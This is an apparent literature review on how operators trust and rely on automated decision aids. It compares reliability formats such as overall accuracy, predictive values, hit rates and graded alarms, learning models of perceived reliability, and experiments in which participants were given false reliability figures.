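| Measure | Aid | Overall accuracy | Predictive values | Hit and correct rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0–100) | 74% | 53 | 53 | 59 |
| | 90% | 77 | 72 | 70 |
| Blind compliance | 74% | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| | 90% | 58% | 48% | 55% |
| Blind reliance | 74% | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| | 90% | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Total score per trial (maximum 15) | 74% | 10.6 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
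| | 90% | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.4 |

The format had a large effect on reliance, especially with the less accurate aid. Students who knew that 92% of its silences were correct relied on 84% of them without checking. Students who knew only that the aid was correct 74% of the time relied on 47%, although its silences were just as accurate. The differences in compliance and trust between formats were not statistically significant.

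The granularity of the information explains much of this. The poorer aid's overall accuracy of 74% understates how often its silences are correct and overstates how often its alarms are. Students who knew only this figure relied less on silences and complied more with alarms than students who knew the predictive values. The better aid's overall accuracy of 90% is misleading in the same way, and average reliance and compliance with that aid differed in the same directions. The compliance differences are too uncertain to be strong evidence on their own, but all four comparisons fit the explanation.

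The results for hit and correct rejection rates are harder to explain. Mistaking these rates for predictive values would fit the group's low reliance on the poorer aid, but not on the better one. With the poorer aid, a student who made this mistake would think that 87% of alarms and 69% of silences were right. With the better aid, the student would think that 89% of silences were right, almost the same as the 90% shown to the overall accuracy group. Yet that group relied on 80% of silences, compared with only 60% in this group. Perhaps students who were unsure what their figures implied looked at the photographs instead.

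Du and colleagues judged the groups by how close their compliance and reliance came to the predictive values. With an NPV of 92%, for example, the ideal reliance would be 92%. This is probability matching, which does not generally earn the most points. Checking a silence that is 92% likely to be right gains at most 0.4 detection points on average (8% of 5). By Schuler's estimate, a check loses nearly 4 tracking points, so students would have done best to rely on every silence, even if the true loss were only half as large. The group with predictive values came closest to this ideal as well.

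The scores support a narrower conclusion than the reliance rates do. Students given either predictive values or overall accuracy scored significantly higher than students given hit and correct rejection rates, mainly because they tracked better, but did not differ significantly from each other. With the poorer aid, students given predictive values scored about 0.4 points more per trial than those given overall accuracy, but the standard error of this difference is about as large. The experiment was too small to show whether the extra reliance raised scores.

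Students given hit and correct rejection rates gave the poorer aid the highest average trust rating of the three groups, yet relied on it least when it was silent. Du and colleagues suggest that a single scale may have been too crude to measure trust, or that students based their trust on how well the aid actually performed, which was the same in every group.

### What changed during the session

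In Schuler's reanalysis, most averages hardly moved between the first and second halves of each block:

| Response | Aid | Overall accuracy | Predictive values | Hit and correct rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind compliance | 74% | 31% → 30% | 19% → 17% | 34% → 31% |
| | 90% | 59% → 53% | 36% → 59% | 57% → 52% |
| Cross-checking of silences | 74% | 52% → 49% | 17% → 14% | 57% → 64% |
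| | 90% | 18% → 18% | 8% → 11% | 37% → 40% |

The exception was that blind compliance with the better aid rose from 36% to 59% among students who knew its predictive values. Their cross-checking of alarms fell by about as much, from 59% to 35%, so they were accepting alarms that they had previously checked. Their accuracy after alarms fell from 85% to 79%, but their average tracking score improved.

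Schuler took this as a sign that people with predictive values were more likely to adjust their behaviour. Another possible explanation is that this group's compliance started lower and had more room to rise. These students began with a PPV of 78% on the screen, while the other groups saw figures of about 90% for the same aid, and the lower number may have made them cautious. In the second half, all three groups complied with between 52% and 59% of alarms, so experience may have removed a difference that the information had created. The rise is only suggestive, because Schuler found no significant effect of experimental half on compliance and does not report a separate test for this group.

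The same students had little reason to start complying with the poorer aid's alarms, which were right only slightly more than half the time. In the second half, 11 of the 20 checked at least 90% of these alarms, and 14 relied on at least 90% of the aid's silences without checking. No other group treated alarms and silences so differently. Only two of the students given overall accuracy, and five of those given hit and correct rejection rates, relied that consistently on the poorer aid's silences. Even with the better aid, only ten and eight did, respectively.

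Students who knew the predictive values also ignored 8% to 9% of the poorer aid's alarms without looking, compared with 2% to 4% in the other groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ignoring these alarms had some justification. With a PPV of 54%, ignoring an alarm is right 46% of the time, and correctly ignoring one, unlike correctly reporting one, loses no points for time.

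Hit and correct rejection rates had the opposite effect on silences. Over the session, the number of students in this group who checked at least 90% of silences rose from 6 to 11 with the poorer aid and from 3 to 6 with the better one. The counts were too small for Schuler to test. Still, checking this often was wasteful, so feedback after every trial did not quickly correct for an unhelpful format.

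All three groups received some form of likelihood information, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the formats is better than no information. Schuler's second experiment, which included an uninformed group, addresses that question.

### Can a hit rate ever help?

Du and colleagues advise designers not to present hit and correct rejection rates directly. As further evidence, they cite an earlier experiment in which, by their account and Schuler's, disclosing a hit rate brought no improvement. But Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) report the opposite in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*. Participants who received information about the automation's reliability detected significantly more of its failures than participants in previous experiments who did not. The improvement appeared when reliability was constant and high, which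 is when people usually detect failures poorly.

The participants tracked a target, managed fuel and monitored a set of gauges. Automation reset gauges that showed abnormal values, but it sometimes missed one, and the participant then had to reset it. The information described the hit rate in words, as "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". Bagheri and Jamieson attribute the improvement to participants allocating their attention more efficiently, apparently because they better understood how the automation behaved.

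A hit rate is more direct in this task than in the drone task. Participants had to find the faults that the automation missed, rather than decide whether to believe an alarm, and a hit rate slightly above 50% means that the automation misses nearly half of all faults. How direct a format is therefore depends on the decision the operator has to make, so Du and colleagues' ranking of formats should not be applied to every kind of automation.

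However, Bagheri and Jamieson's result is not strong evidence that the hit rate itself helped. They compared their participants with those of earlier experiments instead of randomly assigning people to receive the information or not. They also told participants how reliability was related to context, which may have helped more than the hit rate.

The case against hit rates is stronger for alarms, but designers often have nothing else to offer. A manufacturer can measure a detector's hit rate and correct rejection rate without knowing where customers will use it. Predictive values require someone to estimate the base rate at each site and revise the figures when it changes. A PPV calculated for a busy border crossing could badly mislead officers at a quiet one.

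### Counts instead of percentages

If operators must work from hit and false alarm rates, changing how the numbers are expressed can make the calculation easier. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) argued that people reason better with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases as someone would meet them, than with probabilities. The poorer drone aid can be described in either form:

- In probabilities, 30% of trials contain a threat. The aid gives an alarm for 87% of threats and for 31% of harmless cases.
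- In natural frequencies, 15 of 50 trials contain a threat, and the aid gives an alarm in 13 of them. It also gives an alarm in 11 of the 35 trials without a threat.

The reader has to apply Bayes' rule to find the PPV from the first description, but can read it directly from the second as 13 true alarms out of 24, because the counts already include the base rate. Counts lose this advantage if the writer scales both groups to the same size. "87 of 100 threats and 31 of 100 harmless cases" still gives frequencies, but the reader has to supply the base rate again.

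Schuler describes how Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 physicians four diagnostic problems, two about cancers and two about other diseases. The physicians had to work out how likely a patient with a positive test was to have the disease. They succeeded in 10% of cases when the information was presented as probabilities and in 46% when it was presented as natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) later combined 226 performance estimates from 35 articles and confirmed that natural frequencies improve this kind of reasoning.

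It is less clear how much operators would gain from natural frequencies. In these problems, people had time to think and no second task, and the physicians still failed more than half the time with natural frequencies. More importantly, the benefit comes largely from making the PPV easier to calculate. A designer who already knows the PPV can display it, and "13 of 24 alarms are true" saves no arithmetic compared with "54% of alarms are true". Counts might still be easier to grasp or remember, and Schuler's second experiment included them to compare them with percentages.

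### Why an average cannot show when to follow

Predictive values are more useful than overall accuracy because they divide the aid's judgements into two groups that operators should treat differently. Designers can also divide the alarms themselves by likelihood. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, has several levels, such as a "warning" when a threat is very likely and a "caution" when it is less likely.

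Suppose an aid gives 100 alarms, of which 60 are true. An operator who knows only the PPV of 60% has no reason to treat one alarm differently from another. Now suppose that the aid divides the same alarms into 50 warnings, of which 45 are true, and 50 cautions, of which 15 are true. The average is still 60%, but the operator has better options:

| Alarm type | Operator's policy | Correct decisions | Checks |
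|---|---|---|---|
| Single level | Comply with every alarm | 60 | 0 |
| Single level | Check every alarm | 100 | 100 |
| Two levels | Comply with warnings, ignore cautions | 80 | 0 |
| Two levels | Comply with warnings, check cautions | 95 | 50 |

An operator with a single-level alarm could also check 50 alarms chosen at random and comply with the rest, but would make only about 80 correct decisions. Grading the alarms leads to more correct decisions for the same amount of checking because the operator can check where errors are most likely.

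The levels help only if they differ enough to call for different responses. If 65% of warnings and 55% of cautions were true, an operator with no time to check should comply with both, and would be right 60 times, as before. The extra detail would be accurate but would not change the best decision. Likelihood information would also be of little use if the aid's confidence were unrelated to its actual errors. These conditions may partly explain why experiments on case-level information have produced conflicting results.

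The example also suggests that grading should matter most when checking an alarm takes a lot of attention away from other work. An early experiment by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) is consistent with this. Participants tracked a target with a joystick while monitoring numbers, and received either ordinary alarms or alarms with four levels of likelihood. Schuler reports that the graded alarms helped only when the tracking task was difficult. An operator with an easy main task can investigate most alarms anyway. The experiment ran to roughly 8,000 trials but had only six students, so it provides little evidence about how much people differ.

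Du and colleagues report that later experiments, including one by Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), generally found that people trusted and followed high-likelihood alerts more than low-likelihood ones. In their view, the aid mainly helped people manage their attention in both Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment and their own, so the benefit appeared in the task without automation. In the drone experiment, the format of the likelihood information affected tracking scores but made no significant difference to detection.

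### Confidence displays for pilots and soldiers

An aid can also report its confidence continuously. McGuirl and Sarter argue in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* that pilots often misplace their trust partly because they know only a system's overall reliability, which makes it hard to decide in each case whether to follow its advice. Their experiment used a neural-network-based aid that gave advice on in-flight icing. Fifteen instructor pilots knew the aid's overall reliability, and another 15 saw continually updated information about its confidence. Each pilot flew 28 simulated approaches.

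The pilots with updated confidence information had significantly fewer stalls. This supports case-level information more strongly than most of the student experiments do, because the participants were professionals and both groups knew something about the aid's reliability, so the comparison was between kinds of information. However, stalls measure performance and do not show how often the pilots followed or rejected the advice.

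Price (2012) similarly notes that earlier research found that displaying a system's confidence in its own advice can help users match their trust to its reliability from trial to trial. The layout of the display also matters. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) again used the combat identification task, this time to compare four displays of predictive values. Each display showed the value as either a pie chart or a random mesh, and either integrated it with the aid's identification or showed it separately. Du and colleagues report that people depended on the aid more appropriately, and distinguished targets better, with the integrated displays and with the mesh.

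An integrated display may work better because operators can see how likely the aid's answer is to be correct without looking away from it. In a task as busy as the drone simulation, the effort of checking a separate figure could outweigh its benefit.

Information meant to correct operators' trust has been less successful. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), feedback on trust calibration did not make people's use of automated advice more accurate and did not add to the benefits of making the automation more transparent.

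## Can experience replace being told the reliability?

If operators quickly learn how reliable an aid is by watching it succeed and fail, designers gain little by telling them its reliability in advance. Schuler's second experiment on likelihood information tested this by including a group who could judge the aid only from their own experience.

### One aid, three groups

All 78 participants, again university students doing the Michigan drone task, worked with the same aid for 100 trials. The aid gave 60 alarms, of which 40 were true (a PPV of 67%), and stayed silent 40 times, 30 of them correctly (an NPV of 75%). One group of 26 received no likelihood information, another 26 were told the two predictive values, and the remaining 26 were told the same values as frequencies.

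| Measure | Group | Trials 1–25 | 26–50 | 51–75 | 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind compliance | No information | 33% | 43% | 48% | 55% |
| | Predictive values | 30% | 40% | 57% | 57% |
| | Frequencies | 27% | 46% | 56% | 55% |
| Blind reliance | No information | 28% | 32% | 35% | 42% |
| | Predictive values | 29% | 39% | 50% | 51% |
| | Frequencies | 48% | 52% | 57% | 54% |
| Total score per trial (maximum 15) | No information | 9.4 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 11.1 |
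| | Predictive values | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 11.2 |
| | Frequencies | 9.7 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.3 |

Blind compliance ended at 55% to 57% in every group, and averaged 45% over the session without information and 46% with either format. Total scores improved throughout, mainly because of better tracking, and did not differ significantly between groups. By these measures, having to learn from experience did not put the uninformed participants at a disadvantage.

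The results for silences are less clear. Over the whole session, the uninformed group relied blindly on 34% of silences, compared with 42% in the group with predictive values and 53% in the group with frequencies. Schuler found no significant difference (p = 0.13), but a study with 26 people per group could easily miss real differences of this size. The uninformed participants also ended up following alarms more often than silences, although the silences were more often right. The two informed groups followed both about equally often. Silences may be harder to learn about from experience, since this aid stayed silent only about ten times per quarter and people seem especially wary of misses.

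Schuler reports one significant effect on reliance. The extreme strategy of relying on at least 90% of silences was more common among participants given frequencies (10 of 26 in the last quarter) than among those given predictive values (5) or no information (4). However, the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.001 suggests. Adding up the counts from all four quarters gives exactly the reported chi-square statistic of 16.61, but this treats each participant as four independent people. The same test on the last quarter alone gives a p-value of about 0.12.

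### Did informed participants adjust faster?

Schuler concluded that participants with likelihood information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those without it. Both informed groups reached their final level of compliance by the third quarter, while the uninformed group was still changing in the fourth. Blind reliance rose from 29% to 50% over the first three quarters among participants with predictive values, but only from 28% to 35% among uninformed participants.

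This is only a pattern in the averages. To show that one group changed faster than another, a researcher has to test for an interaction, meaning that the effect of time differed between the groups. Schuler reports the separate effects of group and quarter, but no test of their interaction.

The difference in compliance is also small and brief. After 50 trials, the uninformed participants complied slightly more than those with predictive values. In the third quarter, the uninformed participants complied 8 or 9 points less than the informed groups, with a standard error of about 11 points. By the last quarter, the gap was 2 points or less. The third-quarter gap in reliance between the uninformed group and the group with predictive values was larger, at 15 points, but still only about 1.4 standard errors.

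Participants given frequencies do not fit the claim well either. Their blind reliance changed least, by 6 points, because it was already 48% in the first quarter. They may have understood from the beginning that silences were fairly dependable, and so had less to adjust. But the participants given predictive values had the same information and started at 29%, so the high start could also be partly chance.

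Finally, the uninformed participants' data came from an earlier experiment by Schuler, so participants were not randomly assigned to receive information. The task and procedure were the same, but the groups may have differed in other ways. Given these limitations, the claim that information speeds up adjustment is plausible but unproven.

### What the participants were learning

Participants who were given predictive values checked 66% of alarms in the first quarter, the same percentage as the uninformed participants, and then changed their behavior at least as much. If the main problem had been not knowing the aid's reliability, the informed participants should have behaved from the start much as the uninformed group did at the end. Experience must therefore have taught them something that the predictive values did not include.

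The most likely candidate is the loss of tracking points from checking. Schuler estimates that a participant lost nearly 4 tracking points by looking at the photographs. With a PPV of 67%, checking an alarm gains at most about 1.7 detection points on average (33% of 5), and with an NPV of 75%, checking a silence gains at most 1.25. Participants would therefore have earned the most by always following the aid without checking, even if the true loss were only half as large. They could discover this only by seeing what happened to their tracking scores when they looked away. Over the session, all three groups spent more time on tracking and accepted lower accuracy after alarms, which fell from 80–84% to 74–77%.

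In the last quarter, participants still checked at least 40% of alarms. A hundred trials of feedback moved them toward the best policy, but most did not reach it, with or without likelihood information. In this task, telling them what they lost by checking might have helped more. Schuler also points out that a PPV of 67% can leave even an informed operator unsure whether to follow an alarm or check it, so this aid was a hard test for likelihood information.

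### How people learn from successes and failures

Schuler's data show what participants did, but not how reliable they thought the aid was. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) measured that belief in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*. Participants classified ships on a display, received the aid's advice, and accepted or rejected it. After each decision, they saw the correct answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be right.

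In one experiment, the aid was right 75% of the time throughout for one group, while for two other groups its reliability alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 decisions. In another, its reliability fell from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 decisions and then returned to 90%. In a related experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues (2023), the aid's reliability started at either 90% or 60% and then changed to 75% for everyone. Participants received no warning of the changes in any of the experiments.

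Participants' estimates of the aid's reliability moved towards the true value but lagged behind it and did not fully reach it. The most recent outcome had a large effect on these estimates. A period of low reliability also kept them lower even after the aid had improved.

Strickland and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, used the estimates of 240 participants from these experiments to compare eight models of learning. One of the simplest is the delta rule:

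new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the estimate is 75% and α is 0.1, a correct answer raises the estimate to 77.5% and an error lowers it to 67.5%. Each new outcome reduces the weight of all earlier ones, so recent outcomes count most.

The model that fitted best in seven of the eight experimental conditions combines two delta rules, a slow one with a low learning rate and a fast one with a high learning rate. In this model, the person normally gives the slow rule's estimate but switches to the fast rule's when the two differ by more than a threshold, since a large difference suggests that the aid has changed.

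Suppose both estimates start at 90%, the learning rates are 0.03 and 0.3, and the threshold is 30 points. After one error, the slow estimate is 87% and the fast one is 63%, so the person answers 87%. After a second error, the estimates are 85% and 44%. The gap now exceeds 30 points, so the person answers 44%. If the aid is then right, the fast estimate rises to 61%, the gap falls below 30 points, and the person answers 85%.

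This model can explain why people react strongly to the last few outcomes but are slow to forget a bad period. In the illustration, after 40 more outcomes, earlier experience would still make up about 30% of the slow estimate (0.97⁴⁰) but almost none of the fast one.

However, participants differed a great deal. For each of 83% of them, one of the models was clearly better than the rest. Among these participants, one of the two delta-rule models was best for between 26% and 61%, depending on the condition, and a model with no learning was best for between 7% and 47%. Strickland and colleagues also caution that their participants had only one task, and that operators with other work may follow the aid's record less closely and learn more slowly.

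A person's estimate of an aid's reliability is not enough to predict whether they will use it. Hutchinson and colleagues found that participants were more likely to accept advice when they thought the aid was more reliable than themselves. After a period of low reliability, acceptance and perceived reliability also diverged.

*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) evaluated the sensitivity and calibration of users' estimates as their exposure to an aid and the salience of its errors varied. An operator who rated a 70% reliable aid at 50% and a 90% reliable aid at 70% would be sensitive to the difference but poorly calibrated, because both estimates are too low. This operator would choose the more reliable aid, but would probably check both too often.

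### Treating a stated figure as imagined trials

A simple Bayesian way to combine likelihood information with experience is to treat a stated figure as a number of imagined past trials. The figure becomes a beta prior, a probability distribution whose two parameters can represent the imagined successes and failures.

Suppose a designer says that an aid is 90% reliable, and the operator gives this statement as much weight as 20 observed trials, 18 right and 2 wrong. The aid is actually 75% reliable. After 20 real trials, 15 of them right, the operator's estimate is (18 + 15) / (20 + 20) = 82.5%. The table shows how the estimate changes for three different statements, if the aid is right in exactly 75% of the real trials:

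| Real trials | Told 60% | Told 75% | Told 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 20 | 67.5% | 75% | 82.5% |
| 60 | 71% | 75% | 79% |
| 100 | 72.5% | 75% | 77.5% |

If an operator trusts the stated reliability as much as 20 observed trials, the statement and the real outcomes have equal weight after 20 real trials. After 100 real trials, the statement has only a sixth of the weight. An operator who trusted it as much as 100 observed trials would need 500 real trials to reach that point.

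The same calculation suggests why Schuler's uninformed participants were at so little disadvantage. Suppose one of them started with no idea of the PPV, represented as one imagined true alarm and one imagined false alarm. In a typical quarter, the aid gave about 15 alarms, 10 of them true. After that quarter, the participant's estimate would be (1 + 10) / (2 + 15), or 65%, two points below the PPV that other participants knew in advance.

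Few people learn in quite this way, though. A Bayesian model that weights every outcome equally was the best one for at most 9% of Strickland and colleagues' clearly classified participants in any condition. Someone who uses a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1 would give the stated reliability a weight of only 12% after 20 outcomes, but their estimate would never settle. With an aid that is 75% reliable, it would keep fluctuating around the true value with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Such a person discards even an accurate figure too soon, and might benefit more from seeing it repeatedly than only once.

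Experience is also a poor guide to rare errors. If an aid has an NPV of 98%, an operator has a 36% chance of seeing no misses in 50 silences (0.98⁵⁰) and could reasonably conclude that silence is always safe. Accurate likelihood information would prevent that mistake.

### What happens when the stated figure is false

Giving operators false information about an aid's reliability is a stricter test of whether experience can replace information, because they have to overcome what they were told as well as learn from the aid. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, told people that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, when it was always 75% reliable. Participants used it in a dual-task scenario over two days in one experiment and four days in another.

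At first, participants expected the reliability that the experimenters had stated. After the first day, the perceptions of those told 90% no longer differed from the aid's actual reliability, but those told 60% continued to underestimate it until the end of both experiments.

The imagined-trials model does not predict this asymmetry. Since 60% and 90% are equally far from 75%, people should correct for both figures at the same rate. Perhaps they notice failures more than successes. Failures would then quickly discredit an exaggerated figure but seem to confirm one that was too low.

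The false statements had much less effect on behaviour. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found few differences between the groups' use of the aid, which generally stayed the same or increased with experience. Even people who still underestimated the aid used it much as the others did. This supports the idea that operators can learn to use an aid without accurate information about its reliability, although an effect that lasted only for the first few trials would be easy to miss over several days.

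Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, did find a temporary effect on behaviour. They gave younger and older adults slightly different descriptions of an automated system to create different expectations of its performance. These expectations initially changed how much people depended on the system, and the effect lasted through some of the system's successes and failures. With more experience, the effect apparently disappeared, and the errors the system made when it gave an alarm influenced participants more.

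A description that is too pessimistic could do more harm at work than in these experiments. Participants had to keep using the aid whatever they thought of it, so they continued to see evidence that it was better than they had been told. An operator who can switch the aid off may never see that evidence.

### Learning that an aid has changed

Experience becomes more important when an aid's reliability changes, because earlier likelihood information is then out of date. Researchers have often suggested that people lose trust in automation faster than they gain it. If dependence follows the same pattern, operators should reduce their use of an aid quickly after a decline and increase it slowly after an improvement.

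Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked 75 people to rate their trust in an aid after each of 40 trials of a picture-recognition task. The aids were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. An aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. Trust fell further when the participant's final answer was also wrong, and rose further when the aid was right after the participant had initially chosen the wrong picture.

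But a larger effect of each failure does not show that trust falls faster overall. In the delta-rule example, an error lowered an estimate of 75% by 7.5 points while a success raised it by only 2.5. The rule treats both alike, but the error differed more from what the person expected. An aid that is 75% reliable succeeds three times as often as it fails, so these changes cancel out on average. To test for a real asymmetry, experimenters have to make reliability both rise and fall.

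Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) did this with a task in which people judged whether an image was mostly blue or mostly orange. The task was hard because the colours were in a ratio of 51 to 49. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid improved from 50% to 100% reliability for one group and deteriorated from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust declined in both groups. In a new group that started with a 70% reliable aid, trust rose as the aid improved, then levelled off. The very poor start may therefore have been the problem. These participants also received no feedback, so they had little chance of noticing the improvement.

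*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) used a similar design with 80 online participants, who learned the correct answer after every trial. Trust stayed flat whether the aid improved or deteriorated, and was higher throughout in the group that started with the perfect aid. Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilised trust, but they compared their results with an earlier experiment that had recruited people differently, so feedback may not be the only reason.

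Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but it would have done so even if they had never adjusted their dependence. Someone who always follows the aid will be right every time when it is perfect and half the time when it is at chance. Holland and Neyedli interpret the result as a sign of complacency. Accuracy followed reliability more closely in the group that started with the perfect aid, which suggests that this group depended on the aid more.

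These studies give some evidence that trust recovers slowly after a poor start. They do not show that use falls faster than it rises, because the colour experiments did not measure dependence directly and Hutchinson and colleagues found that acceptance did not simply follow perceived reliability.

Operators may also take a long time to notice a decline in reliability. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an aid. They first learned the aid's normal reliability of 75% or 90%. Its reliability then either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning, and participants pressed a button if they thought it had declined.

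Tan and colleagues' statistical model implies that a typical participant had only about a 14% chance of reporting a 10-point decline within 20 trials, but more than a 90% chance within 100. A decline of that size is hard to notice in 20 trials because it adds only two errors on average.

People who started with the 75% aid seemed better at noticing small declines. Over 100 trials, they had an even chance of reporting a problem after a loss of about 2.5 points, compared with 4.6 points for people who started with the 90% aid. But they were also more likely to report a decline when there was none. The model puts the chance of such a false report at 31% with the 75% aid and 9% with the 90% aid. Some of their apparent sensitivity may therefore have been a greater readiness to report declines.

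These participants verified the aid's individual judgements and knew to look for a decline in reliability. Operators who are doing other work and follow alarms without checking them would probably take longer to notice a decline, so a designer who knows that an aid has become less reliable could spare them much of that delay by telling them.

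## Which has the larger effect, the reliability or the information?

Schuler concluded from two experiments that reliability "exerted more influence on behaviors and strategies than likelihood information". Neither experiment could establish this alone. Du and colleagues' experiment, which Schuler reanalysed, compared two aids but gave everyone likelihood information in some format, so it could not measure the effect of having that information. Schuler's own experiment included people who received none, but it could not measure the effect of reliability because everyone used the same aid.

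Comparing the results of the two experiments does not show which has the larger effect, because they used different aids, and threats appeared in 30% of trials in one and 50% in the other. In Schuler's experiment, likelihood information hardly changed average compliance, but it might have had more effect with an aid whose alarms were clearly good or clearly poor. It is fairer to compare how much people's behaviour differed between the two aids and between the three formats within Du and colleagues' experiment.

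### Aids against formats in one experiment

For silences, the answer is close. These are the rates of blind reliance in the first 25 trials with each aid:

| Format | Aid with 74% accuracy | Aid with 90% accuracy | Difference between aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 45% | 80% | 35 points |
| Predictive values | 82% | 92% | 10 points |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 40% | 62% | 22 points |
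| Gap between highest and lowest format | 42 points | 30 points | |

With the poorer aid, the choice of format made a difference of up to 42 points. Moving to the better aid added between 10 and 35. This way of counting favours the formats, however, because it picks out the two most different of three. A more even-handed measure is the average difference between any two formats, set against the average difference between the two aids:

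| Response | Trials | Average difference between formats | Average difference between aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind compliance | 1–25 | 13 points | 23 points |
| | 26–50 | 7 points | 29 points |
| Blind reliance | 1–25 | 24 points | 22 points |
| | 26–50 | 26 points | 19 points |

Reliability clearly had the larger effect on how people responded to alarms, especially in the second half. With groups of 20, chance would produce an average difference of roughly 8 points between formats, so the 7-point difference in the second half is no evidence that the format still mattered. When the aid was silent, the format affected responses at least as much as reliability did.

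Schuler noticed this too. By the second half, relying on at least 90% of silences was more common among people who knew the poorer aid's predictive values than among people who saw either of the other formats with the better aid. Schuler remarked that likelihood information might therefore influence reliance more than reliability does. The statistical tests for this extreme strategy support that remark, with a highly significant difference between predictive values and the other formats (p < 0.001) but only a marginal one between aids (p = 0.07). The general conclusion about "behaviors and strategies" is therefore broader than the study's own data support.

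The evidence that reliability has the larger effect is stronger for performance. In Schuler's reanalysis, the better aid raised the average total score by about 1.3 to 1.5 points per trial, depending on the format, while the best format beat the worst by about 1 point. But a better aid raises the scores of people who follow it even if their behaviour doesn't change. Scores can help a designer choose between improving the detector and improving the display, but they are a poor measure of how much either one changes what operators do.

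### Why the sizes do not settle the question

The size of either effect depends on how widely the experimenters vary its cause. Du and colleagues' two aids differed by 24 percentage points in PPV (54% and 78%) but by only 5 in NPV (92% and 97%). When the aids were silent, the difference in reliability was therefore small and the differences in what people knew were large, so the information could be expected to have the larger effect.

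A wider range of reliability can produce an effect comparable to that of the formats. In another experiment, Schuler gave five groups of 25 people aids with NPVs from 75% to 96% and no likelihood information. In the last quarter, 3 people (12%) in the group with the lowest NPV relied on at least 90% of silences, compared with 15 (60%) in the group with the highest. Among Du and colleagues' participants, changing the format from overall accuracy to predictive values raised the same percentage from 10 to 70. An experimenter could make either reliability or information appear to have the larger effect by choosing suitable aids and formats.

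Schuler's F values were higher for the aid than for the format (35.3 and 9.6 for blind reliance, 57.2 and 3.9 for the total score), but they do not measure how large each effect was. An F value compares the variation associated with a factor with the variation that remains unexplained, so it shows how clearly the experiment detected an effect. Each participant worked with both aids, so the comparison between aids is within the same person, and a habit of checking nearly everything with both aids does not affect it. Each participant saw only one format, so the same habit adds noise to the comparison between formats.

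Suppose, for example, that the better aid raises blind compliance by 20 points, and that one format also raises it by 20 points compared with the other two. Suppose also that people vary about as much as they did in this experiment, and that a person's compliance with one aid correlates at 0.7 with their compliance with the other. The F value would be about 31 for the aid and about 2.4 for the format. A researcher would report a very strong effect of reliability and no significant effect of format, although both changed compliance by the same amount.

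The most serious difficulty is that reliability and the displayed figures rose together when participants switched to the better aid. The overall accuracy group saw 90% instead of 74%, while the group with predictive values saw an NPV of 97% instead of 92%. Reliance rose by 35 points in the first group and 10 in the second, although the aid had improved by the same amount for both. The displayed figures therefore probably account for some of the apparent effect of reliability.

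The participants' own experience can explain very little of the difference in how much they relied on the two aids' silences. In 50 trials, the poorer aid missed two threats and the better one missed one, and nobody could learn from one extra miss that the better aid's silences deserved much more confidence. The participants must have learned of the difference from the screen or inferred it from the alarms, since the poorer aid gave 11 false alarms and the better one gave 4. If false alarms make people rely less on silences, as some experiments on compliance and reliance suggest, that would be an effect of reliability, though not of the NPV.

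### Experiments that vary both

To separate the two influences, an experimenter has to vary the aid's reliability among people who know it and among people who do not. The results still need careful reading, because accurate information should not push everyone in the same direction. It should make people depend less on a poor aid and more on a good one. Imagine an experiment with these rates of dependence:

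| | 67% reliable aid | 80% reliable aid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Informed | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Average | 55% | 65% | |

In this example, reliability changes dependence only among informed operators, so the effect of the information appears only in the interaction between the two factors. A researcher who compared only the averages would find that reliability changes dependence by 10 points and that information does not change it at all.

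Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) used a design of this kind, comparing no aid, a 67% reliable aid and an 80% reliable aid, with informed and uninformed participants. Bryant (2009) describes the kind of device the researchers had in mind in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a report on the Canadian defence research project that included the experiment. A unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes, the device cannot identify the target.

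Wang and colleagues used signal detection theory to calculate how ready each participant was to shoot, and compared this with the readiness that would give the best results. Suppose that with one aid, 67% of unanswered targets are enemies, and that all mistakes are equally bad. The odds that an unanswered target is an enemy are then about 2 to 1, so a soldier should hold fire only if the target's appearance favours "not an enemy" by more than 2 to 1. If 80% are enemies with a second aid, the appearance has to favour "not an enemy" by more than 4 to 1. A soldier who is equally ready to shoot with both aids must be relying on at least one of them too much or too little. If killing a friend is worse than sparing an enemy, the soldier should hold fire more readily with both aids, but the two thresholds still differ.

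This measure avoids the problem in the imaginary table because it counts both relying less on a poor aid and relying more on a good one as improvements. Bryant reports that participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability themselves, and that telling them its reliability led to appropriate trust and reliance. The effect of reliability here therefore seems to have depended heavily on whether people knew about it.

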